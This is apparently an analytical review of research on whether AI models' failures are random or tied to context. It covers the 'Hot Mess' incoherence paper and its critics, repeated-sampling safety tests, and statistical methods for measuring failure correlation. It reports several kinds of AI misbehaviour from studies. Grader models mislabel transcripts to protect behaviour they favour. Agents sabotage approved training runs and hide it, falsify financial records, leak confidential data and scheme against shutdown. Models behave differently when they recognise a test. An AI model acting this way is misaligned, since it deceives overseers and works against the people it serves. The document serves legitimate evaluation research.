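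A commenter on LessWrong, a forum where much of the debate took place, called this trivially obvious because models make more mistakes on harder tasks, but more mistakes do not have to mean more incoherence. A model that gave the same wrong answer to every hard question would have an incoherence of 0 on them. In the formula, a higher μ lowers incoherence if ρ stays the same. On SWE-Bench, both the share of failed unit tests and incoherence generally rose with the number of actions, so ρ must have fallen. This is the best evidence in the paper that chance matters more on longer tasks, and it doesn't depend on the KL measure. However, some of the extra variation may come from the limits on runs, which stopped after 250 messages or an hour. A run that hit a limit counted as having changed nothing.

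Hägele and colleagues also split each question's samples at the median reasoning length, or at the median number of actions for SWE-Bench. The longer samples were substantially more incoherent, although accuracy was similar in both halves.

Larger reasoning budgets, by contrast, improved accuracy and slightly reduced incoherence on GPQA for every model except Sonnet 4. The effect was much smaller than the difference between naturally long and short runs. Hägele and colleagues suspect that models with more room to think catch more of their own errors.

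### Results on model size and averaging

The results on model size are mixed. For Qwen3 models of up to 32 billion parameters, incoherence fell with size on easy MMLU questions and rose on the hardest, though the rise was noisy. Bias fell at about the same pace on all groups of questions, but variance fell much more slowly on the hard ones. Google's Gemma 3 and Meta's Llama 3 showed broadly the same pattern, except that Llama 3 did not become more incoherent on the hardest MMLU questions. Reasoning length predicted incoherence better than size did.

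Larger models also made fewer errors on the easy questions. With yes-or-no scoring, a lower error rate μ would by itself raise incoherence, so a fall in incoherence would mean that ρ had gone up. A higher ρ would agree with Wang's finding that stronger models have accuracies closer to 0 and 1 on individual questions.

Two other lines of evidence point towards more incoherence in more capable systems. In one, Hägele and colleagues trained small transformers (47,000 to 5 million parameters) to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the minimum of a mathematical function. Larger models reduced bias faster than variance. The researchers took this as a sign that models learn the right target before they learn to reach it reliably. But these models always picked their most probable token, so the same starting point always gave the same path. The variance came from using 4,096 different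 starting points, so the experiment provides very little evidence about randomness between samples.

The other is a 2023 survey by Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, one of the paper's authors. Five people ranked 60 AI models, organisms, famous humans and institutions by intelligence, and six others ranked them by how well a single consistent goal could explain their behavior. The entities that seemed more intelligent tended to seem less coherent. The survey measured people's impressions and did not sample any entity repeatedly in the same situation.

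Averaging several answers reduced incoherence, as the theory predicts. Hägele and colleagues drew 320 samples per GPQA question from o4-mini and averaged the stated probabilities in groups of up to 32. Variance fell in inverse proportion to the group size, while bias stayed the same. For a yes-or-no outcome with p = 0.1, averaging 32 samples would cut the variance from 0.09 to 0.0028 and leave bias² at 0.01, so incoherence would fall from 0.9 to 0.22. Unlike averaging, a majority vote can also remove the remaining bias in contexts where the model is usually right. Hägele and colleagues note that neither method is practical for an agent whose actions have lasting effects.

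### The safety questions

Most of these results concern wrong answers to science questions and faulty code. A model can fail at these tasks because they are too hard, which is different from misbehaving. The paper's only safety evaluation is a set of questions about advanced AI risk from Model-Written Evals (Perez et al., 2023), such as whether the model would resist being shut down or accept changes to its training goals. Hägele and colleagues took 30 samples per question.

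In the multiple-choice version, incoherence again rose with reasoning length, but the results were noisier. The published plots leave out question sets with no noticeable trend, so they probably make the pattern look more regular than it was. When Sonnet 4 answered one question about being disconnected, it switched between the two options in almost every sample. Hägele and colleagues chose this example because its variance was among the highest in the dataset.

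Another test removed the answer options and let the models reply freely. It converted each reply into a list of numbers representing its meaning and measured how much these varied. Replies varied more on questions where the models reasoned longer, with a few exceptions. But these questions have no single correct free reply, so the test can't measure bias or calculate incoherence, which requires comparing variance with bias. Some of the variation could also be harmless differences in wording or emphasis.

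These tests record models' statements about themselves. A model that gives inconsistent answers about shutdown might still behave consistently when it can prevent a shutdown, or the reverse. The paper's evidence on misbehavior is therefore much weaker than its evidence on mistakes.

### Treating each output as an independent trial

A related approach comes from reliability engineering, where manufacturers stress a component to make rare faults appear sooner. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) applies this idea to language models by running the same prompts many times, sometimes at higher temperatures. Each output is an independent trial that fails with a fixed probability for that model, prompt and temperature.

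Broadwater tested GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3N E4B on about 90 prompts, five from each of 18 risk categories in the safety benchmark AIR-BENCH 2024. Broadwater sampled each prompt 100 times at temperature zero, 50 times at 0.5 and 20 times at 0.8, and for comparison ran a conventional test with three samples per prompt at temperature zero. Another language model graded the outputs.

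In the conventional test, GPT-OSS scored 0.989 out of 1 and Gemma 0.978. With 100 samples per prompt, GPT-OSS failed in 7.8 percent of outputs and Gemma in 19.5 percent. Most of GPT-OSS's failures were gibberish. Most of Gemma's were replies that did not clearly refuse a harmful request, though only 5.4 percent of its outputs were harmful. At temperature 0.8, GPT-OSS's failure rate fell to about 3 percent, while the other three models' rates changed little.

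Broadwater concludes that shallow testing hides real differences between models. This is true for individual prompts, because three samples will often miss a failure that occurs once in 20 runs. But three samples per prompt estimate the same average as a hundred, only less precisely. The conventional test gives half a point for an unclear refusal, and on that scale Gemma's outputs in the larger test would have scored about 0.88 and GPT-OSS's about 0.92. With around 270 outputs, the standard error should be below 0.02 if the outputs are independent. The gap between the two tests is therefore much too large to result from sampling depth, and may come from a difference in grading or settings.

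To estimate the risk in deployment, Broadwater multiplies the average failure rate by the number of queries. For 100,000 queries, this gives about 7,800 failures for GPT-OSS and 19,500 for Gemma. This expected number is correct for any ρ if users' prompts resemble the test prompts, but when queries share contexts, the actual number varies more around it as ρ increases.

The test's margin of error also depends on ρ, because all 100 samples of a prompt share a context. If ρ were 0.5, Gemma's 19.5 percent would have a standard error of 3 percentage points as an estimate for all prompts of this kind. Treating all 9,000 outputs as independent would give 0.4 points. Broadwater's comparison of temperatures accounts for the shared context by resampling whole prompts to calculate its uncertainty.

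Broadwater calls independence a modeling abstraction and says the method does not cover correlated failures. So the study assumes randomness within a prompt and does not show that failures are mostly random overall. Its results suggest that context matters, because failure rates differed strongly between risk categories.

### Disagreement over the word "incoherence"

*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, by LessWrong user RobertM (2026), objects mainly to the paper's use of the word "incoherence". In ordinary English, an incoherent agent is confused or works against itself, and such an agent seems less likely to carry out a dangerous plan. The paper instead measures incoherence as the share of error due to variance, so a broken model that gives the same output to every input would count as perfectly coherent.

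RobertM imagined a model with a variance of one in a thousand and a bias of one in a million. Its incoherence would be very high, but RobertM saw no reason it couldn't coherently pursue goals against human interests. If the second number is bias squared, a model that misbehaves in one run in a thousand in every context has almost exactly these values. The numbers don't describe what happens in the bad run, which could be confused behavior or a well-executed theft.

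Sohl-Dickstein replied that such a model would still be much safer than one with the opposite proportions. If it pursued a goal it was not trained to pursue, he wrote, that goal "will not be self consistent across instances, or across time." He made an exception for models that developers had trained directly to pursue a harmful goal.

If the misbehavior rate is one in a thousand in every context, copies fail independently, so a large share of them would almost never misbehave at once. But a million runs would still produce about a thousand failures, and those runs could all be pursuing the same goal. A yes-or-no score can't rule this out because it doesn't record which goal a failing run pursued.

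The claim about time has weaker support. Sohl-Dickstein pointed to the rise in incoherence with longer runs, but that result comes from comparing the outcomes of separate runs, so it does not show that a model changes its goal partway through one. A member of the paper's team conceded this in another reply under RobertM's post, proposed the narrower name "cross-sample error-consistency", and said the team had not studied whether errors within a single transcript are correlated. The revised paper uses "error-incoherence" where the original abstract had "incoherence", and Sohl-Dickstein apologized for sloppy writing in the first version of the blog post.

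A commenter also pointed out that varied behavior can be deliberate. The best strategy in many games is to randomize, so a very strong player would make different moves in the same position. Skilful randomizing lowers the error if the score records only whether the player wins, but it looks like noise if the target is one particular move.

### Can the results be extended to more capable AI?

RobertM also thought the experiments could not support conclusions about superintelligent AI. The small models in the optimizer experiment failed because they lacked ability; they had no tendency to pursue a different goal. RobertM read the results on model size as mixed at best, noting that larger Gemma 3 models were less incoherent on four of the five groups of questions.

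Sohl-Dickstein answered that incoherence rises with intelligence in two of the three settings, the survey and the optimizer experiment. Those two settings have the least bearing on variation between a language model's samples. He agreed that the relationship was mixed in the third, which tested actual language models. He put more weight on the link between incoherence and task length, and argued that more capable models will take on longer tasks and so make more incoherent errors.

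On extrapolation in general, he said that trends measured in small systems have often continued in much larger ones, and that he trusts them more than thought experiments. This is a reasonable argument for trends that hold across many model sizes. The trend with reasoning length holds across model sizes within Qwen3, but the trend with size reverses between easy and hard questions, so it is unclear how to extrapolate it.

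They also disagreed about deception. RobertM had complained that the paper all but ignores deceptive schemers, meaning models that hide a goal of their own and act on it when they can. Sohl-Dickstein answered that such a model would produce mostly bias, because it would consistently bring about the wrong outcome. In a reply to another commenter, David Johnston, RobertM argued that deceptive schemers look friendly but "incoherent" while anyone is measuring them. Both claims can be true, because the model's failures would be consistent, and ρ would be high, in contexts where it acts on its goal. A test without such contexts would show only ordinary mistakes, and their incoherence would not be evidence of how the model fails elsewhere.

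Johnston, whose comments led RobertM to correct some statements about the paper's results, defended its relevance. A very competent model with the wrong goal should usually choose the best action for that goal, and so fail the same way each time. High variance with low bias is therefore some evidence against a common fear in AI safety, that a model's abilities will carry over to new situations better than its good intentions. But Johnston thought the paper only very slightly supports the idea that far more capable systems will fail through confusion more often than through scheming.

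### What longer reasoning might stand for

Another LessWrong critic accepted the correlation between reasoning length and incoherence but doubted that it reveals much about models. Harder questions take longer, so long and short runs were compared on the same question to rule out difficulty as the explanation. The critic suggested that even on the same question, a short chain of plausible reasoning may reach only one or two answers, while a longer chain could reach several. Longer runs would then vary more because of the question itself, whichever model was answering.

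The paper does not rule this out. Its results on reasoning budgets suggest that length is not the cause, since most models did not become more incoherent when made to think for longer. Either way, the correlation is useful to an operator who only wants to know whether other copies will repeat a failure, but it gives no reason to expect that shortening a model's reasoning would make its failures more consistent.

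Another objection is that the measure pools several kinds of failure. In a long task, a model may read a safety instruction early on and stop using it thousands of tokens later. It may never learn of a danger because it skips the one tool call that would reveal it. Or it may have all the relevant information and do the harmful thing anyway. The critic who drew these distinctions predicted that forgotten instructions cause most of the incoherence in long runs. To check this, the critic proposed repeating the safety information just before the decision, separately prompting the model to look for more information, and seeing which failures remain.

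Nobody has reported running this test on the paper's data. The result would matter for failures shared across copies of a model, because if models tend to lose track of an instruction once a document is long enough, every copy that reads the same long document is more likely to fail.

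## The case that failures are mostly fixed by the context

Training gives a model habits that are triggered by features of its input. For example, a model asked a question in French will answer in French in practically every sample. If a tendency to misbehave is a habit of this kind, it will appear whenever its trigger does and almost never otherwise. The risk is then concentrated in the few contexts that contain the trigger, and ρ is high.

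Hägele and colleagues argue that small random differences build up over a run unless something corrects them. A stable disposition could correct them. If a model is disposed to prevent its own shutdown and its first method fails, it can try a second. The runs then differ in their details but end the same way.

### Hidden goals, learned triggers and misreadings

At least three causes would produce this pattern. A model might have a hidden goal, such as staying in use, and act on it only when the context mentions a planned replacement and offers a way to stop it. It might have learned to respond to a trigger without having any further goal. For example, if editing the tests earned reward in training, the model might edit them whenever it has permission. Or it might consistently misread a situation, for example by taking "clean up this folder" to include deleting the backups every time.

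In all three cases p(x) is close to 1 where the feature is present and close to 0 elsewhere. A high ρ (or a low error incoherence) therefore doesn't identify the cause, although the right fix depends on the cause. A clearer instruction should fix a misreading but may do nothing about a hidden goal. To tell the causes apart, researchers have to change one feature of the context at a time.

Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, a report on Anthropic's alignment blog, did this with models that grade other models. They collected 18 transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused an operator's instruction on ethical grounds, and asked other models to label its behavior "compliant" or "non-compliant". The correct label was always "non-compliant". One version of the prompt said that developers would use transcripts labeled "non-compliant" to train such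 behavior out of future models. Another version said the same about transcripts labeled "compliant".

Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label in 74.4 percent of 90 calls under the first version and in 3.3 percent under the second. In an equal mix of the two versions, the one-sentence difference between them accounts for 53 percent of the total variance, so ρ is at least 0.53. In a second experiment, agents carried out a whole audit before labeling it. Claude Opus 4.6 gave the wrong label in all ten runs under the first version and in none of the ten under the second.

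In some of their written reasoning, the models seemed to pursue a goal. They acknowledged the refusal, then chose the false label to protect behavior they called correct. But Claude Mythos Preview also mislabeled 27.8 percent of calls when the prompt mentioned no consequence. In the errors of this kind that Lynch and colleagues inspected, the models usually reinterpreted the question and counted a refusal as compliance with some higher rule. A stricter definition of compliance cut Mythos Preview's error rate under the first version from 85.6 to 6.7 percent, but the model then gave no valid label in most calls, usually because it declined to give one. Both motive and interpretation were involved, which the error rate alone would not have shown.

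### Forecasting the riskiest contexts

If a few contexts account for most of the risk, testers need to know the highest rates as well as the average. Jones and colleagues measure the per-context rate of each query in a small test, then use those rates to forecast three quantities for a much larger deployment. These are aggregate risk and behavior frequency, which appeared in the first section, and *worst-query risk*, the highest per-context rate among n queries.

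Let Q(n) be the rate that one query in n reaches or exceeds. A test of 1,000 queries gives a direct estimate of Q(100) but not of Q(100,000). To extrapolate, Jones and colleagues turn each rate p into a score,

ψ = −log(−log p),

which increases with p and has no upper limit. They then rely on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in big samples. Under fairly general conditions, such maxima follow one of three distributions. If it is the one called the Gumbel distribution, the share S of queries that score above ψ follows a straight line on a logarithmic scale, once ψ is high enough:

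log S(ψ) = aψ + b, with a < 0.

Jones and colleagues use least squares to fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test. They then set S to 1/n, which gives a forecast score of −(log n + b)/a for a deployment of n queries, and invert the first formula to convert that score to a rate.

On this line, every tenfold increase in the number of queries shrinks −log Q by the same factor. Suppose that one query in 100 has a rate of at least 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has a rate of at least 10⁻⁴. Then −log Q has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4. Two more tenfold increases take it to 2.67 and then 1.78. The riskiest query in 100,000 should therefore produce the behavior about once in 60 samples, although a tester who took one sample from each of 1,000 queries would probably not have seen it.

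Jones and colleagues first tested the method on misuse. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fine-tuned only to be helpful wrote 100,000 queries for each of 19 questions about dangerous chemicals and pathogens. The targets were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models, all from 2024 and long since superseded. Most tests measured the probability of one fixed sentence containing the answer, or of a keyword within that sentence, because computing this takes only a single pass through the model. The researchers based their forecasts on 100 to 1,000 queries and compared them with the results on 10,000 or more.

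They then studied misaligned choices. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 100,000 system prompts for assistants in 21 fields, such as sales and medicine, with various tones and levels of detail. It answered two-option questions under these prompts: 41 about seeking power, 33 about self-preservation and 33 about self-exfiltration (copying its own weights or important information elsewhere). The per-context rate was the probability of the misaligned option.

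The baseline assumes that the scores of all queries follow a normal distribution, which makes −log p log-normal. It extrapolates from typical queries, while the Gumbel method uses only the riskiest ones. The table gives the average error in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means a forecast was off by a factor of ten.

| Forecast | Line through the top ten | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse, worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
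| Misuse, behavior frequency (1,000 test queries) | 0.76 | 4.04 |
| Misuse, aggregate risk (1,000 test queries) | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Misaligned choices, worst-query risk | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Misaligned choices, behavior frequency | 1.05 | 4.10 |

An error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of 50, so individual forecasts of worst-query risk in the misuse tests could be far off, though 72 percent were within a factor of ten. The forecasts were too low 34 percent of the time, while the baseline's were too low 72 percent of the time. The baseline did worst on behavior frequency, where it was wrong by a factor of about 10,000, so typical queries are evidently a poor guide to how many queries have high rates.

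The experiment with system prompts is the more direct evidence that context matters, because only the system prompt changed while the question stayed the same. The forecasts included cases in which no tested system prompt had pushed the misaligned option above 50 percent. At temperature zero, if a system prompt does push it above 50 percent, every copy of the model with that prompt would choose the misaligned option. However, the forecasting method's advantage mostly disappeared when Jones and colleagues combined the results of ten random questions about the same trait.

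The misuse results measure proxies for harm. One proxy, the probability of a single fixed sentence, leaves out other ways of giving the same answer. Jones and colleagues therefore also drew at least 100 replies to each of 10,000 queries from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those that contained the keyword. Their estimates of worst-query risk were off by an average of 0.17 powers of ten (a factor of 1.5), compared with 0.47 (a factor of 3) for simply reusing the highest rate in the test. But a reply that contains the keyword doesn't necessarily give useful instructions. Likewise, a model's answer to a multiple-choice question may differ from what it does when it can act.

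All of these tests drew their test and deployment queries from the same source, but real users change what they ask, and attackers adapt to the model. The line also depends on just ten scores, so an unusual test set can change its slope, and the largest extrapolation covered three orders of magnitude. Repeated sampling also takes a lot of compute. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) reduces the compute needed by regularly shifting the sampling budget towards partly written outputs that seem more likely to end in the rare behavior.

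### High total risk without a high-risk query

One of Jones and colleagues' findings supports the opposite view. In the misuse tests, aggregate risk could be high even when no query had a high failure rate. If 500,000 queries each have a one in 100,000 chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure is 99.3 percent.

The highest rate also limits ρ. If no context has a rate above p_max, then p² is never more than p_max × p, so E[p²] is at most p_max × μ. Putting this into the definition of ρ gives

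ρ ≤ (p_max − μ) / (1 − μ) ≤ p_max.

If the riskiest query fails once in a hundred samples, ρ cannot exceed 0.01, even if other queries fail a million times less often. Most failures may still come from a small share of contexts, but two copies given the same context will rarely both fail. The misuse experiments mostly show large relative differences between very small rates, so they support the context view less strongly than one might infer from the accurate forecasts.

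### When a rare trigger defeats the forecast

Suppose a model always misbehaves on one query in a million and never on the rest. The ten highest scores in a test of 1,000 queries will almost certainly show no sign of this. Forecasting from those scores works only if the riskiest test queries resemble the riskiest deployment queries, and they don't when the trigger is sharp and rare.

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, found that this kind of forecast can fail on real prompts. They took user prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations, and measured the probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast underestimated the highest rate for all eleven models, which had between 270 million and 32 billion parameters. The error has two model-dependent sources, a tail that bends away from the straight line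 and a rare kind of input that is missing from the test.

One proposal is to fine-tune the model until the forecast matches its behavior. In a game where a small Qwen model had to keep a password secret, optimized attacks made up 0.32 percent of prompts, so a test of 44 prompts usually contained none. Fine-tuning cut the squared forecast error on new passwords by a factor of about 60 and also made leaks much rarer.

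Angell and colleagues had more success without changing the model. They used 30 percent of a set of 7,725 harmful queries to reliably approximate the chance that the worst query in the other 70 percent would exceed various thresholds. But the set consisted of 309 requests in 25 wordings each, and they split it at random. If they assigned each wording separately, nearly every request was in both parts, so few kinds of query could have been missing from the 30 percent.

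### Rates in different scenarios

Studies of *agentic misalignment*, in which an agent harms the people it works for without being told to, resemble deployment more closely than multiple-choice questions do. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch and colleagues ran up to 13 models 20 times in each of three simulated jobs. In the first, a research agent objects to a training run its team has approved, and it fails if it blocks or alters the run without permission. In the second, a company founder wants to hide a payment to himself, and the model fails if it falsifies records. In the third, an AI company publishes a misleading safety result, and the model fails if it sends confidential information outside the company.

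The last column of the table gives an estimate of ρ for an equal mix of the three scenarios, calculated from how often two runs in the same scenario both failed.

| Model | Research run | Hidden payment | Misleading result | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 | 8 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 0.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19 of 20 | 6 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 0.6 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 11 of 20 | 17 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 0.5 |
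| GPT-5.4 | 5 of 20 | 17 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 0.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 7 of 20 | 13 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 0.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 13 of 20 | 8 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 0.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 0.1 |

These are rough estimates from three scenarios that each count a different action as failure. They are probably too low for exact contexts. Another model, the auditor, improvised the users' messages and the tool results in every run, so two runs of the same scenario soon had different contexts. Some of the variation within scenarios may therefore come from the auditor rather than from chance in the model under test.

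Chance still mattered in many of these scenarios. GPT-5.5 helped hide the payment in some runs, refused in others, and in others used the founder's laptop to warn the investors. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the research run in 19 of 20 runs but hid the interference in only 11. Its methods varied, and included replacing a data file with zeros and rewriting the training code. The scenario nearly determined whether Gemini would interfere, but not whether it would hide the interference. ρ therefore depends on whether "misbehavior" means any interference or only the hidden kind.

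*AM-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) covered more situations, with ten models each run 25 times on each of 35 scenarios. Every scenario combines a threat to the agent with an opportunity to misbehave. In one, an office assistant learns from its email that it will be shut down on May 8 and that an administrator could extend its trial. Gemini 3.1 Pro misbehaved in 62.1 percent of all runs, and in 84.6 percent of runs under the kind of threat that affected it most. Both figures average several scenarios, so the rates for single scenarios must vary at least as much.

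Zhang and colleagues also removed the threat, the opportunity or both. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate fell to 34.9 percent with only the threat, 34.5 percent with only the opportunity and 0.3 percent with neither. Some of this drop is expected, since an agent without an opportunity has little to exploit. In an equal mix of the versions with both and with neither, ρ would be at least 0.44. GPT-5.4 mini, by contrast, misbehaved slightly more often with the opportunity alone (18.1 percent) than with both (14.3 percent). Claude Sonnet 4.6 misbehaved in only 0.2 percent of runs, or about two of 875, too few to show how its failures are distributed.

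*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) tested 12 models on two versions of each of 40 scenarios. Models failed in 25 percent of the runs about allocating healthcare resources and in 83.3 percent of those about an education assistant. Both rates cover the same models, so the choice of models doesn't explain the gap. But the rates pool all 12 models, so a 50 percent failure rate in a scenario could mean that half of them always fail there.

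Ruan, Nair and colleagues (2026) used the largest set of scenarios, the 400 tasks in *SchemeArena*, to measure how often five older models, including o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, schemed, meaning that they covertly pursued a goal that conflicted with the task. The published rates for each set-up are averaged over the tasks, so they show the effect of a feature but not the differences between individual tasks. With no added goal, pressure or hint, the models schemed in 22 to 32 percent of runs. Pressure alone added 2 to 8 percentage points. A long-term goal in the prompt, such as making itself hard to replace, raised the rates of the four models with published figures to between 74 and 81 percent. With a light hint about how to pursue the goal, both Qwen3 models schemed about 99 percent of the time, so chance had almost no effect on whether they schemed in a given run.

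The prompt supplied the goal, so these rates partly measure how readily a model follows a bad instruction. But they also show that once such a goal is in the context, the model usually pursues it covertly.

### Does choosing the scenarios exaggerate the spread?

Researchers look for scenarios in which models misbehave. Lynch and colleagues say they searched for interesting failures and tailored scenarios to particular models. A critic can therefore object that the search produced the large differences between scenarios.

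However, a search cannot create a high failure rate where none exists. If a model failed in 10 percent of samples in every context, a researcher could still find a striking transcript by luck, but repeating the scenario would give a rate of about 10 percent. The chance of 19 or more failures in 20 new runs would be around one in 10¹⁸. The results of experiments that change a single feature are also hard to explain as a result of searching, because these experiments compare a scenario with an altered version of itself.

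The choice of which contexts to test can even hide differences between contexts. The model in the first section that misbehaved only on coding tasks had a ρ of 0 when testers gave it only coding tasks.

SchemeArena includes a scenario only if at least one of four models schemed in it, which removes many scenarios with rates near zero. Ruan and colleagues also tested Qwen3-32B on 50 scenarios from before the filter. Its scheming rate was 0 percent with nothing added, 2.2 percent with pressure, 50 percent with a goal, 56.5 percent with both, and 93.1 percent with a goal and a light hint. The absolute rates were lower than in the filtered set, but adding a goal had about as large an effect. In an equal mix of set-ups with and without a goal, ρ would be at least 1/3.

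A simulated scenario can also hide a high rate of misbehavior if the model recognizes it as a test. Lynch and colleagues mention an experiment on an earlier blackmail scenario, in which Claude Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate rose from zero to about 7 percent when researchers suppressed its internal signs of recognizing a test.

The objection is much stronger as a point about how common the bad contexts are. Suppose a model always fails in one context in a million and fails once in a thousand samples everywhere else. Researchers who searched hard might find the bad context and see the model fail in 20 out of 20 samples. Yet over all contexts ρ would be only about 0.001, and 99.9 percent of failures would come from ordinary contexts. Scenario studies have shown that some contexts produce misbehavior almost every time. To show that most failures in deployment come from such contexts, researchers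 would also need to know how often users and operators create them.

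## How to measure the split by repeated sampling

Testers can estimate ρ for a model by running it several times in each context and checking whether its failures recur in the same contexts. The precision of the estimate depends on how they divide their runs between new contexts and repeats.

### The procedure

The tester states a distribution of contexts, such as one month's requests to a coding assistant, and draws n contexts from it at random. The tester then takes K independent samples in each context and counts the failures, x. The average of x/K over the n contexts is the estimated overall rate, μ̂.

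Estimating ρ also requires the average of p². In a context with rate p, two separate samples both fail with probability p². K samples form K(K − 1) ordered pairs, and x(x − 1) of these consist of two failures. The share of pairs in which both samples failed is therefore

x(x − 1) / (K(K − 1)),

and its expected value is p². If M is the average of this share over all n contexts, then

ρ̂ = (M − μ̂²) / (μ̂(1 − μ̂)).

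The method needs pairs of samples, so K must be at least 2. Wang gives a more general version that multiplies the scores of different samples and also works with partial credit.

Squaring x/K instead pairs each sample with itself and counts chance variation as a difference between contexts. The resulting estimate of ρ is too high by (1 − ρ)/K. For the constant-rate model with five samples per context, the estimate would be about 0.2 instead of 0. Adding contexts does not reduce this bias. In Wang's test on mathematics questions with K = 5, an uncorrected estimate of the between-question variance in the difference between two models was still off by 70 percent with 2,000 questions.

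### A worked example

A tester draws 200 contexts, samples each one five times, and counts 100 failures in 1,000 runs. The overall rate μ̂ is 0.1, so μ̂² is 0.01 and μ̂(1 − μ̂) is 0.09. The table shows four ways the 100 failures could be spread across the contexts, listing how many contexts had 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5 failures.

| Pattern | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | M | ρ̂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
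| A: failures always repeat | 180 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 0.1 | 1 |
| B: some always repeat, others never | 140 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0.05 | 0.44 |
| C: expected under Beta(0.1, 0.9) | 158 | 16 | 9 | 7 | 5 | 5 | 0.055 | 0.5 |
| D: expected if every rate is 10 percent | 118 | 66 | 14 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.01 | 0 |

In pattern A, both samples fail in every pair from 20 of the 200 contexts, so M = 20/200 = 0.1 and ρ̂ = (0.1 − 0.01)/0.09 = 1. In pattern B, ten contexts fail five times and 50 fail once. A context with one failure has no pair in which both samples fail, so only the ten contexts with five failures contribute to M. Therefore M = 10/200 = 0.05 and ρ̂ = (0.05 − 0.01)/0.09 ≈ 0.44.

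Pattern D is what chance alone would produce if every context had a 10 percent failure rate. The probability of no failures in five samples is then 0.9⁵, or 59 percent, which is about 118 of the 200 contexts. The other 82 fail at least once although they are no riskier. M equals μ̂², so ρ̂ is 0.

B and C have similar values of ρ̂ but describe different models. In B, half of the failures come from ten contexts where the model always failed, and each of the rest was the only failure in its context. In C, the model failed two, three or four times in each of 21 contexts. Testers should therefore publish the failure counts per context as well as ρ̂.

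The estimate for B is also not precise to two decimals, because M depends entirely on ten contexts. A rough 95 percent interval runs from 0.27 to 0.62. A tester can calculate such an interval by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly drawing 200 contexts at random with replacement from the original 200, keeping each context's five samples together, and recalculating ρ̂ each time.

### Error bars for the overall rate

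Miller's treatment of error bars is the starting point for much of the later work. If a tester averages K samples in each of n contexts, the variance of the estimated rate is

Var(μ̂) = (Var(p) + E[p(1 − p)]/K) / n.

Repeats reduce only the within-context part. In terms of ρ, the same formula is

Var(μ̂) = μ(1 − μ)[1 + (K − 1)ρ] / (nK).

The factor in square brackets is the design effect from the discussion of copies that share a context. A tester who treats all nK runs as independent omits this factor and therefore understates the uncertainty whenever ρ is above zero. The table gives the standard error, in percentage points, for three of the patterns.

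| Pattern | All runs treated as independent | Correct, for all contexts of this kind | Correct, for these 200 contexts only |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (ρ̂ = 1) | 0.9 | 2.1 | 0 |
| B (ρ̂ = 0.44) | 0.9 | 1.6 | 0.7 |
| D (ρ̂ = 0) | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

For pattern A, the correct 95 percent interval is 5.8 to 14.2 percent, while assuming independence gives 8.1 to 11.9 percent. The tester can find the standard error for the correct interval without knowing ρ by calculating the failure rate in each context, taking the standard deviation of those 200 rates, and dividing by √200.

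*Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) includes the formula that treats every run as independent, but its results do not seem to rely on it. The team ran GPT-4o with web search 64 times on each of the 26 hardest questions in GAIA, a test for tool-using AI assistants, and 6.6 percent of the runs gave a correct answer. The formula would give a margin of 1.2 percentage points either way, but the paper's table gives 5.6, which is close to what the 26 question averages imply.

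The last column of the table above applies only to the rate on these 200 contexts. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a report from the US standards agency NIST, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) call performance on a fixed set of questions "benchmark accuracy" and performance on the wider population "generalized accuracy". In pattern A the model always gives the same result in the same context, so the tester can be nearly certain of the rate on the 200 contexts and still be unsure of the rate in other contexts. Wang criticizes the developers of Terminal-Bench, a test of agents that work on the command line, for publishing intervals that account only for the noise between runs.

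Contexts can also come in related groups. If a tester writes ten wordings of each request, the wordings are not independent draws from the population, so the tester has to treat each request as one unit when computing error bars. On DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, Miller found that this correction tripled the standard error.

### Dividing a fixed number of runs

With a fixed number of runs, using a new context for each run gives the most precise estimate of μ. Mustahsan and colleagues give an example with 400 runs and a between-context variance five times the within-context variance. Running each of 100 contexts four times gives a standard error 68 percent lower than running each of ten contexts 40 times.

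Estimating ρ requires only a few repeats per context. The next table divides 1,000 runs in five ways and gives approximate standard errors for two of the example models, both with μ = 0.1. The figures for 20 contexts are especially rough.

| Contexts × samples | Error in μ̂, if ρ = 0.1 | Error in ρ̂, if ρ = 0.1 | Error in μ̂, if ρ = 0.5 | Error in ρ̂, if ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 × 1 | 0.009 | no estimate | 0.009 | no estimate |
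| 500 × 2 | 0.010 | 0.057 | 0.012 | 0.065 |
| 200 × 5 | 0.011 | 0.036 | 0.016 | 0.063 |
| 100 × 10 | 0.013 | 0.033 | 0.022 | 0.076 |
| 20 × 50 | 0.023 | 0.045 | 0.048 | 0.15 |

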